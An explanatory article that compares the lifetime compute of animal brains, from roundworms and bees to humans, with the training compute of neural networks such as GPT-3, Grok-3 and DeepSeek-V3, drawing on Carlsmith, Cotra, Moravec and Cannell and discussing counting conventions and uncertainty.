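# Comparing the compute budgets of animal brains and artificial neural networks

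## What is compared, and what the comparison is for

Animal brains and artificial neural networks both use an enormous amount of computation to learn from experience. A compute comparison sets the total a brain computes during the years in which it learns against the total a computer uses to train a network. Expressing both totals in the same unit puts a honeybee, a raven, a person and a language model on one scale, which some forecasters use to predict when AI will match people. The figures are rough, so researchers in this area count in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and an estimate for a brain is good if it is within one order of magnitude of the true value.

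### Neurons, parameters and training

The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the textbook account of how they work. A neuron receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends its own along a fibre called the axon. A synapse is where one neuron's axon meets another's dendrite. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, a brief electrical pulse called a spike runs down the axon. At a synapse, the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage, and the expected size of that change is the synaptic weight. Weights change with the activity of the neurons on either side, and most theories of learning in the brain start from those changes. Neurons also signal through gases that diffuse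 between cells and through direct electrical contacts, and the brain's non-neuronal cells may take part too. Estimates of the brain's computing differ partly because some count more of this activity than others.

An artificial neural network is a program loosely modelled on this arrangement. In place of synaptic weights it has parameters, numbers it multiplies its inputs by before adding up the results and passing them on. In the simplest designs, each parameter requires about one multiplication and one addition every time the network processes an input, according to Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI is "transformative AI"). Cotra and Carlsmith both wrote their reports at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

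The parameters start as random numbers. During training, the network processes an example, and the training program measures how far the output is from the desired one and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This repeats, often billions of times, in a process that Holden Karnofsky describes on his blog Cold Takes as massive trial and error. Running a network means using it after training, and one run takes far less computation than training does. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, as many as it would need to label a billion pictures.

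### Rates and totals

The unit of comparison is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers on a computer. FLOP/s (FLOP per second) is a rate, like a car's speed, while FLOP is a total, like the distance the car has covered. A good deal of confusion about brains and computers comes from comparing a rate with a total.

Cotra turns a rate into a total as follows. Suppose that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and that a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. Then

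10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

An error in either factor passes straight into the answer. If the true rate is 10¹⁶, the total is 10²⁵.

Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is an estimate of how much computing power a computer with the right software would need to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. Nobody has counted floating-point operations in a brain, and it may not perform any. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 percent. These estimates cover only arithmetic, because he assumes that the computer has all the memory and internal communication it needs, which real computers often lack.

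### Three budgets, and which one is "training"

The "compute" of a brain might refer to any of three quantities. The first is the rate at which the brain computes, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human on the estimate above. The second is lifetime compute, the total from birth or hatching to maturity, which Cotra calculates as about 10²⁴ FLOP for a human. The third is evolutionary compute, the total for all the nervous systems on which natural selection acted before the species appeared. Cotra's very rough figure for humans is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

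The brain's momentary rate of computation corresponds to the speed at which a trained network runs. Finding a counterpart to training is harder. Epoch AI, a research group that published a guide to Cotra's report in 2022, attributes the difficulty to the question of whether the human brain was "trained" for one lifetime or for the whole history of neurons. The two answers give compute estimates that differ by seventeen orders of magnitude.

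The case for comparing training with a lifetime, rather than with evolution, is that the processes are similar. During childhood, the strengths of a brain's synapses change in response to what it sees and does, much as a network's parameters change during training. Evolution never adjusts a synapse in a living animal. It can also pass on only a limited amount of information. Moravec (1998) pointed out in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that the human genome holds a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons. The rest has to come from growth and experience.

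The case for comparing training with evolution is that newborns and networks start from different points. A newborn has an innate prior, meaning all the structure a learner has before experience, including wiring, reflexes, drives and rules for learning. Cotra's examples include a sense of what faces look like and an expectation that objects have edges. A network starts with only its architecture and random initial settings. If natural selection did the work of producing the newborn's prior, training a network may have to repeat some of that work.

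In *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that pre-training belongs somewhere between human learning and human evolution. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. His evidence is the difference in sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level. Models train on trillions of words and word fragments, far more than any person encounters. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that pre-training is an attempt to do the work of both childhood and evolution, though it differs greatly from both. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. He also suspected that evolution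 might have supplied something that pre-training may not, such as the emotions that steer human decisions.

Cotra doubted both extremes, and her forecast gave a weight of 10 percent to evolution's budget and 5 percent to the lifetime budget. If a training run needed evolution's full budget, human designers would have saved almost no compute over simulating natural selection from a nerve net of a few dozen cells. If it needed only a lifetime's compute, algorithms written in 2020 would have to learn about as efficiently as a child, but models of the time were already trained on many lifetimes of data.

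I think lifetime compute is still the better match for training if the aim is to compare the learning that one system does.

The comparison leaves out the value of the innate prior, so a brain's total is the compute used to learn with a large innate prior, while a network's total is much closer to the compute needed to learn from scratch.

### From Moravec to Cannell

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early comparison, which was of computing rates, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he began with the retina because he understood its function and could compare it with computer vision programs. He estimated that matching its detection of edges and motion would take 10⁹ operations per second, then scaled up by the number of neurons to get 10¹³ for the whole brain. He extrapolated the historical fall in computing costs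 and concluded that a $10,000 computer would reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030.

In the 1998 paper, Moravec scaled by volume instead, which raised the estimate to 10¹⁴. He also charted animals and machines together by speed and memory, placing a robot van of the time level with a housefly. He based his predicted dates on the speed needed to run a mind, although he recognized that learning would matter. He expected large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the training once. Manufacturers would then copy the result into every machine, which animals can't do for their young.

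The standard objection is that fast hardware is useless without the right software, and Moravec had further arguments against it. Carlsmith describes the version that applies to machine learning, which is that a developer needs enough compute to train the system as well as to run it. This helps forecasters because training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so an estimate of training compute is at least a partial measure of how hard the software is to produce.

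Cotra's report took that step in 2020. It used facts about the brain to estimate the total compute needed to train a transformative model, one whose effect on the world would rival that of the Industrial Revolution. It gave a central date of around 2050 for such a model, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges to be about twenty years too late.

Cotra wanted a single threshold, but Jacob Cannell had a broader aim in an October 2022 post. He estimated total compute for several animals, from a roundworm to a human, and for neural networks, from one that recognizes handwritten digits to large language models. He then sorted them all on one scale.

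### P = C × T

Cannell's name for lifetime or training compute is cumulative optimization power, and he writes it as

P = C × T

where C is the number of operations in one step and T is the number of steps. For a network, a step is one pass through the training procedure. For a brain, Cannell takes C to be roughly the number of synapses and lets each step last a hundredth of a second. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 10⁴ synapses and matures in about 10⁵ seconds, which makes 10⁷ steps, so P is 10⁴ × 10⁷ = 10¹¹ operations.

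Cannell goes beyond the formula and claims that the capability of the best systems rises in proportion to P, provided that the architecture and the learning algorithm are flexible and efficient, and that capacity (the most information that the synapses or parameters could hold, in bits) is roughly in proportion to the data. He expects this because brains use a lot of energy and computers are expensive to run, so natural selection and markets both weed out learners that waste operations.

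The evidence cannot show that intelligence rises "in proportion" to P, because intelligence has no agreed unit in which one animal scores ten times another. Observers can check only whether learners with a larger P are, by and large, more capable. The claim is also harder to refute because it covers only the best systems. If a badly designed network used 10²⁴ FLOP and learned very little, Cannell would call it inefficient without giving up the rule. Because P is a product, a large network trained briefly can have the same P as a small one trained for longer, although their abilities may be quite different.

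### Uses, and the order of work

Compute comparisons need the least precision when they are used to rank learners, because the totals run from 10¹¹ to 10²⁵ and an error of a factor of ten matters little over that range. Judging how efficient an algorithm is takes more precision, and it requires two learners that reach the same level at the same task. If one of them used a hundredth of the compute, it had a better algorithm or a better start. Such differences undermine a ranking by P, which works only if learners are about equally efficient and goes wrong wherever their efficiency differs greatly. Forecasting requires both a brain's total as a target and a guess at how much more or less efficient today's algorithms are than the brain's. For the lifetime reading, Cotra guessed that developers would need about a thousand times the brain's total.

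The work goes in this order:

1. Estimate the lifetime compute of each brain.
2. Estimate the training compute of each network, counting the same kinds of operation on both sides.
3. Put the totals on one scale and check the order against what the animals and the networks can do.
4. Compare learners on the same task. A bee and a Go program have almost no abilities in common, so their places on a general scale reveal little about either algorithm.
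5. Separate compute from data. Equal totals can hide very different amounts of experience, and few-shot learning (picking up a new category or task from a handful of examples) may depend on what came before.
6. Decide how much of evolution's compute to add to the brain's side.
7. Test the claim that the more a learner computes in its lifetime, the more it relies on acquired knowledge, which is what it stores from its own experience or training data, and the less on its innate prior.
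8. Choose the total that a human-level system would need, and work out when developers could afford it.

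## Estimating the lifetime compute of a brain

Of the two factors in a brain's lifetime compute, the number of seconds comes from the animal's life history. The rate is harder, because a brain has no specification sheet, so researchers build it up from counts of cells and signals:

rate = (synapses × signals per second × FLOP per signal) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron)

A signal here is one spike arriving at one synapse, so a neuron with 5,000 outgoing synapses sends 5,000 signals each time it fires. The second half of the formula covers the firing decision, the step that determines whether a neuron's combined incoming signals make it fire.

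### The rate for a human brain

Most of the estimates that Carlsmith found give a human neuron between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain.

The number of signals per second depends on how often neurons fire. Carlsmith thinks many older estimates set this rate too high, often assuming about 100 spikes a second, which some neurons can reach but few can sustain. Rates recorded in living animals are mostly between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second, and even those may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. One estimate is that more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. The best evidence comes from the brain's energy use. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second, and that an average of 1.8 would take more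 energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second across the brain.

Each signal then takes between 1 and 100 FLOP. The low figure is right if a computer only has to add the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The high figure includes computing how a signal's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that this takes 40 FLOP, and the rest is a margin for other processes at the synapse.

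Lifetime compute should also include the compute used to change synapses during learning. Neuroscientists disagree about how brains learn. In the simplest models, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity on both sides of it, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per change. Structural changes are much rarer. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith guesses that 1 to 100 FLOP per signal is enough to cover learning too, though he counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the method.

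For the firing decision, the cost depends on how much detail a model of the neuron needs:

- 100 FLOP/s per neuron pays for one very simple operation every hundredth of a second, like the one a unit in an artificial network performs.
- About 10,000 FLOP/s pays for a model by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons.
- About 1,000,000 FLOP/s pays for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane.

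Multiplying these per-neuron figures by 10¹¹ neurons gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same range as for the synapses. The ranges match even though synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, because a synapse requires computation only when a signal arrives, at most once a second on these estimates, while a computer has to update its model of each neuron 100 to 10,000 times a second.

Brains have other ways of sending messages, but Carlsmith doubts that they add much to the brain's compute. A neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of neuropeptides, which are larger signalling molecules that drift slowly to groups of cells. Non-neuronal cells are about as numerous as neurons, but each uses only about 3 percent as much energy, which suggests that they don't do most of the computing.

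The whole-brain range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, with 10¹⁵ in the middle, comes from Carlsmith. Its ends are less certain than they look, because he started from one FLOP per signal, added a margin of two orders of magnitude, and checked that the result covered the models he found plausible.

### Three other routes to the same number

Counting signals is what he calls the mechanistic method. He also tried three others that don't start from a count of synapses and spikes.

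The functional method estimates how much compute a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina. Two newer neural networks predict the spikes that retinal cells send, and scaling them up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this little weight, because the networks may be far bigger than the job requires. He also applied the method to the visual cortex, using an efficient image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second, roughly as fast as people recognize them. If labelling pictures takes up 1 percent of the visual cortex's capacity, and the classifier would need a hundred times more compute to be as reliable as a person, the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other guesses give 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He concedes that he made these percentages up,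 and suggests that it may not make sense to ask what fraction of the visual cortex's work a classifier does.

The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's compute. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases at least eight bits, so a computer with the brain's power supply could perform at most about 10²¹ of them per second. The brain could in theory exceed this limit by computing in ways that erase very few bits, but that seems unlikely given how much energy its parts use. One spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

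Carlsmith's figure for the communication method comes from the research group AI Impacts, and he didn't vet it. AI Impacts estimated how much traffic the brain's connections carry, then applied the ratio of traffic to FLOP/s found in a handful of computers to get 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The agreement among these results supports the estimate less than it appears to. The visual-cortex figure depends on guesses so uncertain that it could have had almost any value, and the physical limit rules out only numbers a million times larger than 10¹⁵. The main evidence for the estimate is still the count of signals.

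### From a rate to a human total

Cotra's total for a human lifetime was 10²⁴ FLOP. Cannell gets 10²⁵ from much the same biology.

He starts with about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and an average of about one spike per second, which he rounds to 10¹⁴ operations per second. These operations are sparse, meaning that they happen only at synapses where a spike has just arrived. He then converts them into dense operations, in which a computer works through every connection at every step, even where the input is zero. His conversion factor is about a hundred, which matches the gap between the average rate of 1 spike per second and the maximum of about 100. At 100 steps per second, a synapse that receives one spike is idle for the other 99. So 10¹⁴ sparse operations become 10¹⁶ dense ones, and

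10¹⁶ per second × 10⁹ s = 10²⁵.

Without the conversion, his total would be 10²³, a tenth of Cotra's instead of ten times it. The conversion is reasonable for estimating the compute needed to run a brain-like network on hardware that can't skip zeros. But it overstates the brain's own work, because it counts 99 multiplications by zero for every operation that changes anything. Multiplications by zero can also be counted or left out for artificial networks, and a fair comparison has to treat them the same way for both.

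### The honey bee, worked twice

A honey bee has about a million neurons. Cannell gives it 10⁹ synapses, lets each one operate 100 times a second, and ends its learning after about ten days, or 10⁶ seconds:

10⁹ synapses × 100 per second × 10⁶ s = 10¹⁷ operations.

Carlsmith estimated only the human brain, but his parameters carry over. Taking the middle of each range, with the same synapses and the same ten days:

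- Signals: 10⁹ synapses × 0.3 per second × 10 FLOP = 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s
- Firing decisions: 10⁶ neurons × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s
- Total: 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 10⁶ s ≈ 10¹⁶ FLOP

With every parameter at its lowest the answer is 2 × 10¹⁴, and with every parameter at its highest it is about 10¹⁸.

The two central estimates differ by only a factor of ten, partly by chance. Cannell's firing rate is more than 300 times higher, but he assumes a tenth as much compute per signal and leaves out firing decisions, which make up three quarters of the second total. The lower firing rate also may not apply to a bee, because the energy argument behind it concerns the human cortex.

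### Firing rates, lifespans and sleep

The choice between peak and average firing rates affects the signal half of the formula more than any other ordinary choice. Lowering the rate from 100 spikes a second to 1 cuts that half by a factor of 100, and lowering it to 0.1 cuts it by a factor of 1,000. The compute for firing decisions doesn't change, because a computer has to update its model of a neuron whether or not the neuron fires. This is why the bee's total fell by only a factor of ten.

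The choice of when learning ends matters less. Cotra counts 32 years, up to peak productivity. Counting only the first five years of a person's life would divide the total by about six, and counting all of an 80-year life would multiply it by two and a half. Cannell's ten days for the bee are a stranger choice, because a summer worker usually starts foraging in her third week as an adult, so the count ends before she has learned which flowers are worth visiting. She lives for about six weeks as an adult, and counting all of them would multiply her total by about four.

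The larger fault is that he uses different cutoffs for different species. He counts compute up to maturity for most of his animals, but up to about age 30 for people, who reach sexual maturity at less than half that age. This roughly doubles the human total relative to the others. A single cutoff, such as age at first reproduction, would be easy to apply, though none will suit every animal.

Whether we count sleep makes little difference to the estimate. Excluding eight hours in every 24 would reduce the total by only a third, and there is a good case for including them. Neurons keep firing during sleep, and many neuroscientists think sleep helps strengthen memories.

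### Checking synapse counts against wiring maps

Cannell had no synapse counts for most of his animals, so he estimated them by assuming a typical 1,000 synapses per neuron. His figure for the bee has the same ratio. Researchers can now check this ratio against wiring maps, which they make by cutting brain tissue into extremely thin slices, photographing the slices with an electron microscope and tracing every neuron from one slice to the next.

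The first complete map, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986. A map of a fruit fly larva's brain followed in 2023, and in 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain. Nobody has mapped a whole mammal brain at this level of detail, but researchers have mapped small pieces, including a fragment of human cortex (2024) and a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex (MICrONS project, 2025).

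| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 302 | about 7,000 | about 23 |
| Fruit fly larva, whole brain | 3,016 | 548,000 | about 180 |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | about 139,000 | about 50 million | about 360 |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | about 84,000 | about 523 million | about 6,000 |
| Human cortex, fragment | about 16,000 | about 150 million | about 9,000 |

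The ratios for the mouse and human pieces are rough, because many of their synapses belong to neurons whose cell bodies lie outside the sample.

If a bee's neurons are as well connected as a fruit fly's, a bee has about 4 × 10⁸ synapses, and Cannell's figure is two to three times too high. An estimate of 1,000 synapses per neuron is far too low for a mammal's cortex. It is closer for the whole brain, because most of a mammal's neurons are in the cerebellum, where the most common type has only a handful of synapses. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. At 9,000 synapses each, that makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which is close to Cannell's human figure and near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Dividing that total by the number of neurons in the whole brain gives a little under 2,000 synapses per neuron.

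The assumed synapse counts are probably right to within a factor of about three, which makes them one of the more reliable parts of the calculation. But a wiring map shows connections and gives little information about how often they carry signals or what the signals do. The worm's wiring had been public for 34 years when Carlsmith wrote, but nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

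### Dendrites, and neurons without spikes

The formula treats dendrites as passive cables that carry signals to the cell body, but some dendrites also produce their own spikes. In one set of recordings from living animals, they did so five to ten times as often as the cell body.

Dario Amodei, who advised on Carlsmith's report, gave a reason to think that this adds little compute. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and determining whether to fire takes 10. The neuron then uses 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each of which adds up its own hundred and performs a 10-FLOP operation on the sum before passing on the result, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because a dendrite is a tree, it can't have more such branches than inputs, so they could multiply the compute by at most about eleven.

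This works well if the computer processes every input at every step, but less well if most inputs are silent and the computer skips them, because the branches may still need updating every millisecond. A hundred branches at 10 FLOP each, updated a thousand times a second, require 10⁶ FLOP/s per neuron. That would raise the middle estimate a hundredfold, but only to the top of the range that already covers the Hodgkin–Huxley model.

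One experiment suggests a much higher figure. David Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex. The network needed seven layers and takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run. If every neuron in the human brain needed as much, the brain's rate would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about two million times the middle estimate. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulation, a far smaller network was enough. Carlsmith treats the finding as suggestive but not strong. The researchers expected that a smaller network could do the same job, and they were trying to match the neuron's voltage and the timing of its spikes very precisely, which the brain's tasks may not require. Predicting a system can also take more computing than the system itself does, as when a supercomputer forecasts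 a hurricane. Even so, if the usual human estimate is much too low, dendrites are the most likely reason.

Neurons that don't spike cause a different problem. Most neurons in *C. elegans* release their chemical signals continuously, in amounts that rise and fall with the cell's voltage. A formula based on spikes would therefore wrongly put the worm's computation close to zero. The alternative is to count an update of every synapse at fixed intervals. Cannell's interval of a hundredth of a second gives his total of 10¹¹, and a thousandth would give 10¹². Modelling the worm's 302 neurons in as much detail as the Hodgkin–Huxley model would bring the total to 3 × 10¹³. All of these are defensible, so the worm's figure is less certain than the human one, even though its wiring is better known than that of any other animal. Insects are an intermediate case, because the first stages of their visual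 systems also work largely without spikes. For those cells, Cannell's 100 updates a second may be more accurate than an average firing rate measured in mammals.

### Whether a brain has a FLOP count at all

An estimate of a brain's compute is the number of FLOPs a computer would need to imitate the brain, since a brain, strictly speaking, has no FLOP count. That number depends on how closely the computer imitates the brain.

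Carlsmith uses the V100, a graphics chip that can perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, to show how far off the mechanistic method could be. An engineer who didn't know how the chip worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle. With 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a billion cycles per second, the estimate would be 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses may be a similar mistake if the brain's real unit of work is larger than a synapse, and some evidence suggests that it is. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways, so a model with far fewer parts might do the same job.

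He accepts that the "FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" is not a well-defined quantity, and says he is instead estimating how much compute would be enough to do what the brain does. He imagines a builder who wants to know whether she has enough bricks to bridge a river, when the only existing bridge is made of steel. The steel bridge isn't equal to any particular number of bricks, but she can work out a number that would do the same job, though a cleverer design might need fewer. Similarly, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is an estimate of a sufficient budget, and the minimum could be much lower.

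This estimate is useful for judging whether a computer is powerful enough. It is less useful for claiming that a network learned a task with a hundredth of the brain's compute, because the estimate for the brain could be thousands of times too large. Ranking animals against each other is affected least, since the same method applies to all of them.

### How large the error is

For the human brain, a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s over 10⁹ seconds gives a lifetime total between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²⁴ give or take two orders of magnitude. Choosing a different age for the end of learning adds only a little to this uncertainty. The range is not a hard limit, as the dendrite experiment shows. Cannell thought he could estimate most animals' totals to within about one order of magnitude, which is too confident unless everyone first agrees on what to count. The bee's total is also uncertain by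 about two orders of magnitude, and the worm's by at least that much.

Ratios between species are more reliable than the totals. On Cannell's figures, a person's lifetime compute is 10⁸ times a honey bee's (10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷). If both totals were ten times lower, the ratio would still be 10⁸. If a signal takes 50 FLOP instead of 10, or a neuron has to be modeled in more detail, both species' totals rise together.

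The ratio is still uncertain because some errors differ between the two animals. Their synapse counts could each be wrong by a factor of about three, and their learning periods by a factor of a few. Their average firing rates may differ by as much as a factor of ten. The neuron that needed a seven-layer network was a pyramidal cell, a type that insects don't have, so complicated dendrites might raise the human total without raising the bee's. These errors are mostly independent and won't all point the same way. Together they make the ratio uncertain by about a factor of ten in each direction, giving a range of 10⁷ to 10⁹. For two mammals with similar brains, the uncertainty should be smaller, perhaps a factor of three to five, provided that both estimates use the same rule for when learning ends.

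This uncertainty does not cancel when one of the two learners is a computer. A network's FLOP are operations that a chip actually performs, so any comparison with a brain carries the full two orders of magnitude of uncertainty in the brain's estimate.

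## Estimating the training compute of a network on the same terms

The operations in a training run happen on a chip, so its owner could count them, but most leading developers no longer publish the total. Outsiders usually estimate it either by counting the arithmetic the network requires or by working back from the chips that did it. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues described both methods in 2022, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the manual for its database of models, still uses them.

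### Counting the arithmetic

For a language model the first method comes down to a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) that the model processes in training.

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token. The forward pass, in which the token goes through the network, takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, working back from the output layer by layer. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. The second result is used to continue to the layer before. Each of these calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP per parameter.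 Updating the parameters adds little arithmetic by comparison, because it happens only once for a large batch of tokens.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) uses 3.14 × 10²³, which is practically the same. The rule is less accurate for small models. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count for the original 2017 transformer came to 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The rule gives a higher figure, 9.5 × 10¹⁸, because almost a third of that network's parameters are in lookup tables that turn words into numbers without multiplication. In GPT-3, such tables hold well under 1 percent of the parameters.

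### Working back from the chips

The second method needs no knowledge of the network's design:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed a chip achieves in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, OpenAI's picture-completion model. OpenAI reported using about 2,500 days of chip time on V100s, which have a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 30 percent utilization, the training compute was about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

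Epoch AI prefers to count arithmetic operations where it can, since utilization is often a guess. A wrong guess adds little error, though, because utilization typically varies by less than a factor of two.

If a developer publishes neither a model's design nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from test scores. It plots scores against compute for models with known totals, then finds the compute that matches the unknown model's scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its figure for DeepSeek-V2 was almost five times too high. It used this method for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These estimates can't be used to check whether compute predicts ability, because they are based on the assumption that it does, and Epoch AI warns against using them that way.

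### The largest runs beside the human range

The estimate for a human lifetime was 10²⁴ FLOP, with a range from 10²² to 10²⁶. Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute by certainty, and the 90 percent range extends by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction, depending on the grade.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | parameters and tokens published |
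| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | parameters and tokens published |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | low precision |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | high precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | no range given |

Networks passed the middle of the human range around the start of 2022. Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021, fell just short of it, at 9 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Google's PaLM clearly exceeded it six months later. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ FLOP, the top of the range. Even if Epoch AI's estimate is three times too high, Grok-3 used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

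The figures for 2026 are much less reliable. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and one more year at that pace would take the record to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The hardware for such a run exists. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Running it for 90 days at 40 percent utilization would give roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is an upper limit for one site, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used so much compute to train a single model.

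By contrast, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, many of them far less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). They include models that advanced the state of the art. His colleague Jared Kaplan explained that better algorithms now account for most of the gain in ability. In a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that McCandlish's "most" allows exceptions. He suspects that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more, and he tries out a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.

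At the end of 2026, the largest known training compute totals are a few times above the human range, while many of the strongest models are still within it. The forecast covers what passing the range shows about ability.

### Making the totals mean the same thing

The backward pass accounts for two thirds of a network's training compute. No one has found a separate phase like it in a brain, where synapses change during normal activity. Whether this difference matters depends on the brain estimate. Carlsmith's allowance of 1 to 100 FLOP per signal is meant to cover learning, so the full 6ND is a fair match for it. Cannell counts one operation per synapse per step and adds nothing for learning. Counting one operation per parameter per token in the same way gives GPT-3 a total of 5 × 10²² operations, a sixth of the usual figure.

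6ND is a dense count, which includes every multiplication by zero, while Carlsmith's count is sparse and includes only the signals that occur. The zeros are hard to remove from the network's count because their number depends on the design. Some networks have units that output exactly zero for most inputs, while others produce hardly any zeros. It is easier to make the brain's count dense by including every synapse at every time step. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 100 steps a second and 2 FLOP per synapse, a human brain would need 2 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 10⁹ seconds.

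That dense total doesn't include learning, so it should be compared with the forward passes alone, which are a third of each figure in the table. GPT-4 then comes to 7 × 10²⁴, below the human range. Grok-3 and Grok 4 come to about 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 1.7 × 10²⁶, near the top of the range but within it. No known training run has then passed the human range, and the milestone of February 2025 no longer holds. The dense count overstates the brain's own work, so it isn't better for every purpose. But a claim that networks have overtaken the brain by a factor of five depends on the counting convention, and using the dense count removes the whole lead.

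Many recent models do skip work on a large scale. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all the parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times too much. The usual count for these models therefore already follows the sparse rule, at least for whole blocks.

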